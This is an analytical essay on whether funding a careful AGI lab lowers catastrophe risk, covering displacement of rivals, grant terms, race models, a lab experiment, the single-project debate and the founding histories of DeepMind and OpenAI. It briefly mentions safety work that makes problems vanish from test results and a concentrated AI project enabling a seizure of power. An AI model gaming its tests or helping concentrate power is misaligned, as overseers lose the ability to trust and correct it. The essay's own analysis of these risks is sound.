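Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, study investors who compete with each other to own socially valuable assets. They find strategies with more impact and higher financial returns than the most common kinds of social investing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that impact costs money, because the comparison is with other social investors. When those investors all bid for the same admirable firms, they drive up the price, so one who looks elsewhere can do more good and pay less. That investor may still earn less than investors who care only about profit. Oehmke and Opp report that the two models lead to the same main conclusion, that funds with no explicit concern for the counterfactual may simply replace profit-driven investors.

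Green and Roth also find that a firm can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. Presumably this is because a profitable firm can raise money from ordinary investors, leaving socially responsible investors' money for firms that need it. A careful AGI lab that becomes profitable might likewise draw investors away from careless labs, but it would also have more to spend on building AGI quickly.

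Some evidence suggests that real funds behave like the ones with a narrow mandate. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* found that responsible funds hold firms with less pollution, safer workplaces and more satisfied employees. But it found no evidence that firms behaved any better when an outside event changed how much responsible money was available. Private investors may be more likely to make a difference. *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?*, by Cole, Jeng and colleagues, found that private investors with social aims are more likely than traditional ones to back new industries, and are more patient and more willing to take risks. An AGI team with an unfashionable design and no product might need such an investor, though a team of well-known researchers probably wouldn't.

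### Safety work the company would have paid for

Some funders give a lab money only for safety work, to avoid funding AGI development. This can also crowd out the lab's own spending on that work.

Safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so even a company that cares only about profit will pay for some. It will spend on safety until another dollar on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If somebody else pays for safety work the company was going to buy, the company can spend its own money on something else.

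Suppose a lab has $100 million and wants to spend a tenth of its money on safety. If a funder pays for $4 million of safety testing that the lab had already planned, the lab effectively has $104 million. If it still spends a tenth on safety, total safety spending rises from $10 million to $10.4 million. The other $3.6 million goes into building AGI faster, even though the funder's accounts will show a $4 million safety grant.

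A grant is less likely to free up a lab's money when it pays for work that companies have no commercial reason to fund, such as research on how governments could verify a treaty limiting AI, because the lab may not have planned to spend anything on it. People who care about catastrophe may also do the same work better than the staff a company would choose, who might be content to make a problem disappear from the test results. And if labs' safety budgets are small, grants can't free up much money.

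The case for funding public safety research instead of the careful team is weaker if the labs would have done that research themselves. The funder then can't claim the full benefit of the research, and the grant saves money for every lab that uses the results, including the careless ones.

### Staff

People are harder to replace than money, so a safer project is more likely to displace a riskier one by competing for staff than by competing for investors. Suppose the riskier project needs eight engineers to begin and has five. If the funder rejects the safer project, three of its engineers join the riskier one, which can then begin. If the funder supports the safer project, those engineers stay, and the riskier project has to find three others.

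The money stops the project in this way only if three things are all true. Perhaps there is a 50 per cent chance that the riskier project would have relied on those three engineers. If so, there might be a 40 per cent chance that it can't quickly find others, and then a 60 per cent chance that its founders give up rather than wait. None of these figures is very low, but multiplied together they give a 12 per cent chance of displacement, which is less than half of the 26 per cent needed to break even on cumulative risk in the running example.

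I expect funders to exaggerate the first of those figures. Engineers who choose a project because it is careful are unlikely to have a careless one as their second choice. They may go to another cautious lab, do safety research, or leave the field. The careful team's money may also bring new people into AGI development and train them, and some will later take what they have learned to a competitor or start one.

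Pay is the best evidence that experienced researchers are scarce. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One researcher who moved to Meta denied that he and his colleagues had received anything like that, so the figure may describe a few offers at most. Even a few such offers would show that these researchers are hard to replace.

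This scarcity helps a small funder less than one might hope. At $5 million a year, $100 million would pay for the whole careful team for twenty years. If the team raises its salaries, engineers become slightly more expensive for everyone, and employers who can't match the offer lose people. Those employers might be universities or other careful teams, while a riskier project with a rich founder will be among the last to run short of engineers.

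### Computing power

The supply of chips is limited in any given month, so a project that rents a thousand takes them from another customer. The customer who goes without is usually the one willing to pay least, which is unlikely to be a well-funded AGI project. Over a few years, higher demand leads suppliers to build more chips, so the extra order adds to the supply instead of taking from a rival.

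Computing power on the scale AGI developers use now costs far more than most donors can give. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal, worth tens of billions of dollars, for up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. Google also owns DeepMind, so one AGI developer is paying another for computing power. The deal may leave DeepMind with fewer chips for a while, but it also gives Google more money to buy new ones.

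A shortage of chips would also be more likely to delay a riskier project than to stop it. In Gan's scenario, halving the computing power a lab uses for research delays the lab by only about four months.

Money is the least promising thing to take away from a riskier project whose founders are already well known, and a small funder can't buy enough computing power to matter. The remaining option is to recruit the project's people, especially its founders, because a group of engineers without a leader is not yet a project. An ordinary job offer may be enough to change a founder's plans before he has raised any money.

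### Terms that make displacement likelier

A funder who wants to displace a riskier project should ask the careful team to hire the people who would start it. Suppose the team can name two researchers who plan to found a rival and are still looking for investors. The funder can make part of the grant conditional on hiring them, and give them shares that they keep only if they stay for several years. The funder can check this much more easily than a general claim that the careful team will "attract talent", because it knows whose plans have to change.

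Hiring can also take a whole company out of the competition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, along with most of its staff, and reportedly agreed to pay the company about $650 million. Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses and stopped competing to build the most powerful models. But its former leaders went on to build models for Microsoft. Because the hire also strengthened Microsoft, it replaced a riskier project with a safer one only if Microsoft is the more careful of the two.

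If careful AGI projects become known for hiring anyone who threatens to start a careless one, more people will make that threat. Similarly, in Oehmke and Opp's model, an entrepreneur's ability to choose dirty production works almost like an asset, because the responsible fund will pay to prevent it.

An acquisition or merger goes further, since it can take over the riskier project's staff, code and computers together. Few donors could afford one, though a funder could encourage two small teams to combine before either has grown. The effect on risk then depends on how careful the combined project is. In the running example, leaving the riskier project alone gives a cumulative risk of 55.2 per cent. If it merges with the safer one and the combined project is as careful as the safer team was, the cumulative risk falls to 42.4 per cent. If the combined project's own risk is halfway between the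 two teams', at 20 per cent, the cumulative risk is 48.8 per cent. If the careless founders end up in charge, the merger doesn't reduce the risk. Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, reduced the number of separate groups, but we can't tell from that alone whether the risk went down.

A funder could also promise the careful team money that it receives only if a riskier rival appears. The funder then pays nothing if the riskier project was never going to start. Suppose the riskier project has an even chance of starting, and funding the careful team has a 40 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected cumulative risk is 45.6 per cent with no funding, 47.6 per cent if the funder pays at once, and 44.4 per cent if the funder pays only when the rival appears.

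Waiting probably makes the rival harder to stop, because a riskier project may already have its investors and staff by the time it is visible. If the chance of stopping it drops from 40 to 20 per cent, the conditional grant raises the expected risk to 46.1 per cent, and the funder would have done better to keep the money. The break-even chance is again 26 per cent, regardless of how likely the rival was to appear. The funder also needs someone other than the careful team to decide when a rival has appeared, because the team gets the grant if one has. Meanwhile, the team's members need a reason to remain available, perhaps a small retainer for safety research.

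In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

A promise like this is most valuable when a riskier project makes it. Suppose the hacked-together project agreed to stop if the careful team came close to AGI, and the careful team had an even chance of getting there first. If nothing else would stop the riskier project, it would have to keep its word 52 per cent of the time for the funding to leave cumulative risk unchanged. If the careful team makes the promise instead, it limits how much risk the team adds to the field. With an even chance that the team would eventually stop in favour of another careful project,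 adding it would raise the risk by about 2.2 points instead of 4.5.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, and OpenAI had not announced that any rival met its condition, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI would keep the promise. OpenAI decides for itself which projects count as safety-conscious and how close they are to AGI, and a public statement of principles is much harder to enforce than a contract. The labs that disappointed Tallinn had declined to endorse a six-month pause, and stopping for good in favour of a competitor would be a much bigger sacrifice for a company.

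A funder of a small team could ask for a firmer grant agreement, one that names the conditions under which the team must stop, lets an outside panel decide when they have been met, and requires the team to hand over its safety research to the leading project. The funder should ask before the team has other investors, because they will have paid for a share in an AGI project and won't want it to give up when AGI is near.

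## How rival developers respond to another project

The calculations so far assumed that other developers would behave the same with or without the new project. But developers watch each other, and a new project can make them hurry, skip precautions or, in some circumstances, take more care. It can therefore change the risk from projects it doesn't replace.

A small response from rival developers can reverse the effect of funding a safer project. Suppose the riskier project in the running example starts whatever the funder does. If only the first AGI matters, adding the safer project lowers the risk of catastrophe from 23.3 to 20 per cent, but this gain disappears if the other three projects each become 4.4 percentage points riskier in response. If every project can cause a catastrophe, adding the safer project raises the risk from 55.2 to 59.7 per cent, but this increase disappears if the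 other three each become 2.7 points safer.

### Why a newcomer can make everyone less careful

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Bova and colleagues describe how a firm that cuts safety gives its competitors a reason to cut theirs too. The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

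Suppose two teams know each other's capability, 0.7 for the leader and 0.5 for the other. The team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins, so the leader can take some precautions and still win. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the trailing team would rather win with almost no precautions than lose. The leader can prevent this only by limiting its own safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the trailing team has less reason to risk disaster, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

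The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. The lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams, a quarter with three and a fifth with four. With full enmity (e = 1), the average risk of disaster is then 67, 75 and 80 per cent respectively.

In this version of the model, a newcomer that ranks third or lower changes nothing, because the leader worries only about its closest rival. A newcomer that ranks second does harm by narrowing the lead, but this assumes it would drop its precautions to win. A leader that knew the newcomer would never drop them would have less to fear from it. So a safer project needs its rivals to believe it is careful, which is hard when care is difficult to observe and every developer claims to be careful.

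Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities can raise the risk. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. A leader that learns it is far ahead can keep its precautions, but one that learns a rival is close has to give up nearly all of them. This matters most when the winner takes almost everything, because a close rival is less alarming if the runner-up would still do well.

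*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

In their model, each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

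The critical number also matters to a funder considering helping an existing lab instead of starting a new one. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. With few firms, it can also lower the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because firms can do more safety work alongside their other research, but in a crowded field it raises that chance. So if there are only two or three serious developers, a funder may do better to expand the most careful one than to start another.

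However, the same paper finds that "cautious public entry" can improve matters in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. A convincing promise by one firm to go slowly should have a similar effect on its competitors. One plausible reason is that developers have less to fear from losing to a careful rival, since they would probably survive.

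A cautious entrant still adds a competitor, so it helps only if it reassures rivals more than it pressures them. A government is better placed to manage this than a small funder because it can pay for a project that never needs to win and can write the project's priorities into law. A private AGI start-up will soon need investors, most of whom will want it to win.

### How much faster the others go

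Gan puts numbers on the response. In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing power between research, safety work and customers. With N labs, lab n chooses the share of computing power it spends on research, xₙ, to make this payoff as large as possible:

Uₙ = e^(−[H(x₁) + … + H(x_N)]/N) × e^(−rT(xₙ)) × (Πpₙ + B)

The first factor is the chance that everyone survives, where H(x) is the danger that builds up when labs do research at pace x. The second discounts for waiting, where T is the number of months the lab takes to finish and r is 0.25 per cent a month. The third is what the lab is worth if nothing goes wrong. The lab keeps a basic value B in any case and has a chance pₙ of winning a commercial prize Π, which Gan sets at three times B.

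Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against a given rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

Suppose a lab is considering a delay of one month, which would reduce the danger from research at its pace by V. Because its own systems carry only one Nth of the industry's danger, the total falls by V/N. The delay costs the lab r in waiting and κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of the prize, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and multiplying by N gives the hurdle, the smallest V at which a racing lab accepts the delay:

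V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, each would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the risk by at least 8.3 per cent. If one rule set the pace for everyone, no lab would fall behind by waiting, and the labs together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent. Such a rule would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 but cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent.

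| Labs racing | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four labs, research already uses 95 per cent of computing power, which is the maximum because the other 5 per cent is reserved for safety. Adding a fifth lab therefore changes nothing in this version.

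A third lab raises the hurdle mainly because each lab then takes account of a third of the danger instead of half. It hardly changes what any one lab gains by finishing a month sooner, which is 2.5 per cent with two labs and 2.75 per cent with three. The 22 points of risk that a third lab adds therefore do not come just from making the other two hurry.

That is because the baseline fixes the total amount of danger, so adding a lab makes each lab's research less dangerous. Gan fixes the total to isolate the strategic effect, not to estimate the physical risk from an extra lab.

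Gan also gives a formula for the case where each lab's danger stays the same however many labs there are. Combining it with Gan's other results gives rough figures that the paper doesn't report. Two labs would each use about 35 per cent of their computing power for research, and the total risk would be about 56 per cent. A third racing lab would push each of them to 50 per cent, raising the risk from those two alone to about 60 per cent. The third lab's own danger would bring the total to 75 per cent. By this count, the rivals' response adds some risk, but most of the increase comes from the new lab itself.

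Labs can slow down in a crowded field because each has only a small chance of winning. If the danger from each lab is fixed, the hurdle with five labs is 7.5 per cent, the same as with two labs, but the total risk is higher with five.

### If the newcomer holds back

Gan also calculates what happens when one of three labs does less research than the others. If it spends 10 per cent of its computing power on research, its two rivals cut their shares from 50 to 46 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 per cent. If it spends 5 per cent, they cut theirs to 44 per cent and the risk falls to 65 per cent. If it spends 0.06 per cent, the level that would be best for all the labs together, they cut theirs to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. In each case, limiting one lab reduces the risk by less than a third as much as applying the same limit to all three.

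Gan doesn't compare these cases with a field of only two labs, but the funder needs that comparison. A restrained third lab is safer than a racing third lab but riskier than no third lab. With research at 10 per cent, if the funder's restrained lab replaces a racing lab, the risk falls by 7 points, from 75 to 68 per cent. If it joins a field that would otherwise have had only two labs, the risk rises by 15 points, from 53 to 68 per cent. The funding therefore lowers the expected risk only if the chance of replacing a racing lab is above 15/22, or about 68 per cent.

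| Third lab's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Break-even displacement, Gan's baseline | Break-even displacement, fixed danger per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 68% | about 63% |
| 5% | 65% | 55% | about 47% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 18% | about 5% |

The last column uses the 56 per cent risk for two labs instead of 53 per cent. This change matters most for the slowest lab. A lab that does almost no research also adds almost no danger, and much of the harm it appeared to cause came from dividing up the danger differently.

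The racing lab might also start anyway, making the restrained lab a fourth. If the danger per lab is fixed, adding a lab at 10 per cent research to three racing labs would raise the risk from 75 to roughly 80 per cent. A funder who was certain that the racing lab would otherwise start would need about a 40 per cent chance of stopping it to avoid raising the overall risk. Adding a lab at 0.06 per cent would leave the total close to 75 per cent.

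Backing a slower lab lowers the chance of displacement that the funder needs to break even, but it probably also makes displacement less likely. A lab at 0.06 per cent would finish about four years after its rivals and would have little chance of the prize. Few investors who want a stake in AGI would choose it over a racing lab, and most ambitious engineers wouldn't either. A lab at 10 per cent would be about ten months behind and might still attract people who would otherwise have joined the racing lab, but the funder would need a much higher chance of displacement to break even.

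Restraint in these figures means only slower research, since every lab spends the same 5 per cent on safety. A project that took better precautions but matched its rivals' speed would put as much competitive pressure on them as a careless one, so any benefit would have to come from its own lower risk.

When one lab slows a little, its rivals don't always follow. Their chance of the prize rises, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe and so a reason to slow down. But a lab that had a small chance has also become a more serious contender, which makes a further head start more valuable to it. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if

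Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs, the other lab always slows. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. Gan's three-lab scenario is exactly on the boundary, so a small amount of restraint gets no response, though a large amount does slow the others.

The condition applies when the labs start out level, and it describes how they respond when an existing lab slows down, so it doesn't cover how rivals respond to a new lab. But it suggests that a safer project can set an example more easily in a small field, since rivals in a large one may treat its restraint as an opportunity.

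Better safety work can also make rivals go faster. If all three labs in Gan's scenario devoted 25 per cent of their computing power to safety, they would raise the share used for research from 50 to 75 per cent by taking it from serving customers, but the risk would still fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk at the old pace would be 63 per cent, but the labs would speed up and raise it to 66 per cent. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. A funder who pays for safety research that every lab can use can therefore expect to lose some of the gain, but not most of it.

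These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. This choice sets the strength of the race, which strongly affects the results. If arriving early counted for half as much, three labs would spend about 8 per cent on research and the risk would be 49 per cent. If it counted for twice as much, they would race at the upper limit. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, a common rule removes only 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 in the main case.

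### When rivals restrain each other

In Gan's model, each lab picks a pace once and keeps to it. Real developers can change speed when they see what others are doing, which may help them slow down together. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

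Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays within what society can handle. Once that firm goes beyond this level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If both race, the more advanced firm keeps moving further beyond the safe level, but if both pace themselves, they advance at rate g.

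A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the safe level in one number, the effective hazard. They find three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or pace themselves.
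- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

A firm that races instead of pacing gains capability faster by 1 − g. If its rival does the same, the extra capability is worth only α − β, because the rival's progress takes away some of the profit. The firms race when the danger is too small to outweigh even this reduced gain. If the rival's path is fixed, the extra capability is worth the full α, so a firm slows down while its rival keeps racing only if the danger is larger.

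For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety improves at half of full speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In an illustration with an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace themselves. But if a firm that starts slightly ahead slows down alone while its rival always races, it ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced, so the firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants.

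A model of AI racing from the policy research organisation RAND similarly suggests that incentives will favour faster development until developers can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks.

Fudenberg and Koh don't model a third firm, so their results don't directly show whether to fund one, but they do show how a newcomer might disrupt pacing between existing firms. One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing itself. A newcomer trying to catch up may be hard to distinguish from a firm that has stopped pacing itself, even if the newcomer intends to slow down later. Even in the equilibrium where firms pace themselves, the one that is behind races until it catches up. A safer project that starts late would probably have to do the same, and existing firms might not wait for it.

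On the other hand, the danger in this model depends only on the most advanced firm. A newcomer that stayed well behind would add no danger, and if it sped up safety research, it would make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety progress reduces what a firm gains by racing, because firms that pace themselves can also move faster. It also encourages racing by making it less dangerous, since a racing firm gets less far ahead of what society can handle, but in this model that effect is weaker. Firms may still race even when safety progress is very fast.

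Information also has a different effect here than Armstrong and colleagues found. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the range where the threat of a race deters both firms from speeding up, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models.

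The two results are compatible because teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues choose their level of safety only once. Learning that a rival is close can lead them to cut safety, and they have no later chance to punish a rival for doing so. Teams in a continuing relationship can punish a rival that cuts safety. A safer project that opens itself to inspection will probably do more good if its rivals also open themselves to inspection and can adjust their speed. If rivals are already committed to developing AGI as fast as they can, publishing how close the safer project is may only alarm them.

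### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100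 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

People chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk of losing everything was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The 90 per cent group took a lot of risk. Over a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would tie and average 6.8 points each, because they would face a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

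Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. They had expected that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a separate test of willingness to gamble would predict how they played. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the other groups behaved.

The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This fits the idea that cutting corners spreads from one developer to another. It might also mean that safe play encourages safe play in return, which is what someone funding a safer project would hope. But each choice depends on everything that has already happened in the game, so the pattern doesn't show that one Unsafe choice caused the next.

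The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for players' first moves. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler version of the analysis, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play overall.

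Every player also had exactly one competitor, so the experiment can't show whether adding a competitor makes people less careful. Unsafe choices might have been just as common without any rival, since they earned more in each round. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AGI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The experiment gives some reason to think that developers will copy each other's carelessness, but it doesn't help a funder estimate how another project would affect the rest of the field.

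### One project or several

Some proposals would reduce the number of competitors, and perhaps the danger of the race, by combining all AGI development in Western countries into one project, probably with close ties to the US government. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad.

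A single project would have no Western rivals to race, but Forethought thinks this benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow several separate projects. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. The race models above leave out these incentives, so they may exaggerate the harm that a newcomer does, particularly one that is good at finding other companies' mistakes.

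A merger could also give the United States a longer lead over China by combining all the computing power in one place, and so more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by centralising its own development and speeding up, or by interfering with the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow such a large project. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a comfortable lead.

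The effect of the number of projects on security is also uncertain. With fewer projects, there would be fewer places to steal a powerful model from, and a single project could have the government's best protection. But a single project would also be a more valuable target and would attract more serious attacks. The risk of theft matters to a small funder because a new team probably could not defend itself against a state. A riskier developer that stole the careful team's model would get its capabilities without having to adopt its precautions.

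The deciding factor for Forethought is the concentration of power. A single project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and would be closely tied to the government. A small group could use it to seize control of a country, perhaps permanently. Rules could limit the project's power, but Forethought has seen no plan that would clearly stop the project from ignoring them once it was strong enough.

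This is a good objection to looking only at accidents. If a permanent dictatorship would mean that people had lost control over their own future, it is one of the catastrophes a funder is trying to prevent, and an independent project that makes one less likely reduces the total risk in a way that all the race models leave out. But whether this justifies funding the project depends on how large the other dangers are. The note's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend is below 10 per cent. Someone who thought 75 per cent more realistic, as in Gan's main scenario, would have much more reason to accept concentrated power in return for a slower race. Forethought acknowledges that the benefits of a slower race could outweigh the dangers of concentrated power.

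A funder is choosing whether to add one more project to the field, and the effect depends on how many serious developers there already are. When there is only one, a second independent developer provides a check on it. When there are already five, a sixth adds little to that check, but is still another place to steal a model from and, if it succeeds, another possible source of catastrophe. The case for funding a newcomer as a safeguard against concentrated power is therefore strongest when one developer is increasing its lead over the rest. But to be a safeguard, the newcomer would have to keep up with the leader, and the race models suggest that a close rival makes a leader cut its precautions.

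## What happened after safety-minded labs were founded

Three of today's leading AI developers, DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021), began as what some people saw as safer projects. Fear of dangerous AI influenced founders of all three, and people with similar fears helped fund them. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without these labs, but their founders and funders left some record of which rivals they feared, and most of what those rivals did next is public.

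### DeepMind

Shane Legg started an AGI team with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, a year after proposing a parent organisation for such teams. His case for the proposal had depended only on his expectation that somebody would build AGI, not on any particular rival.

Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn both invested early in DeepMind. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that investing in the company first made both men fear that AI might destroy the human race. If so, they can hardly have invested to keep a riskier project from starting. Kahn's account may be wrong about Tallinn, who has elsewhere traced his worries to essays by Yudkowsky that he read before DeepMind existed. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology. Tallinn's explanation that he invests to displace "money that doesn't care" dates from 2023, long after his investment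 in DeepMind.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which ended the early investors' stakes and any influence that came with them. Facebook had reportedly tried to buy the company too, so the most likely alternative to Google was another very large company. Either could give the team far more researchers and computers than its first backers could.

When DeepMind was founded in 2010, hardly any company was openly trying to build AGI. There was no named riskier project for it to stop, and it doesn't seem to have taken people away from one. Hassabis and Legg had been researchers at University College London, and without DeepMind they might well have stayed in academic research for some years. Google would still have become a big AI developer, since it started its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, but it might have taken longer to make AGI an explicit aim.

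DeepMind's clearest effect on the field was that it frightened people into starting a competitor.

### OpenAI

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made public much of its founders' private correspondence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the emails, including some that OpenAI published in its own defence. The lawsuit settled little because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. The emails are better evidence of the founders' reasoning than anything they said afterwards, though Sam Altman wanted Musk's money when he wrote to him.

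On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the top fifty researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world's benefit. In June he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

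Altman assumed that Google would continue its project alongside OpenAI's, and he hoped OpenAI would finish first. If the risk depends on who builds AGI first, this is the argument for adding a safer lab, but it works only if the new lab is fast as well as careful.

Musk worried most that one company would control AGI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because he believed it wanted one mind to rule the world. In another email from the case, listed by Tech Emails, OpenAI's founders shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". So when they called their project safer, they partly meant that it would spread power more widely. A project can do that and still be as likely as its rival to lose control of an AGI.

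Three weeks after the launch, one of Musk's correspondents made a similar objection, telling him that making AI open to everyone would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being because it would help with recruitment.

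DeepMind also used recruitment to fight back. On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman wrote that he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He was passing on a rumour, but OpenAI acted on it. The day after the launch, it raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers, as Greg Brockman, another founder, later confirmed.

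If Altman's information was right, this is the clearest attempt at displacement in the history of the three labs, and an established company made it against a newcomer. It failed despite Google's money. Musk had asked that morning whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and a less certain answer might have made the launch much harder. But by then the team had a mission, a billionaire backer and an announcement due that afternoon, so a funder who wants to hire away a rival's founders needs to reach them much sooner.

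Brockman's notes on pay from the following February are unusually good evidence of where OpenAI's people would otherwise have worked. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 a year, and Facebook's AI laboratory had made Wojciech Zaremba a verbal offer of about $1.25 million. OpenAI was also recruiting Ian Goodfellow from Google Brain and Andrew Tulloch from Facebook, who were earning about $765,000 and $800,000 a year, largely in shares. OpenAI was competing for these people with the companies its founders feared, and they would not have gone into safety research or left the field if there had been no careful lab to join.

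Losing these researchers should have slowed Google and Facebook a little. Sutskever thought that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computing clusters mattered less, so on his view the companies lost something hard to replace. But they could afford to keep recruiting, and the researchers who left went on to have new ideas at OpenAI.

OpenAI also gave another large company a reason to supply AGI developers. In September 2016 Altman forwarded proposed terms from Microsoft. Microsoft would provide $60 million of computing power for $10 million, and OpenAI would advise it on what to offer in its cloud service. The $50 million discount was worth more than the $38 million that the Los Angeles Times says Musk invested in the lab's first years. The terms weren't binding, but the two companies kept working together, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

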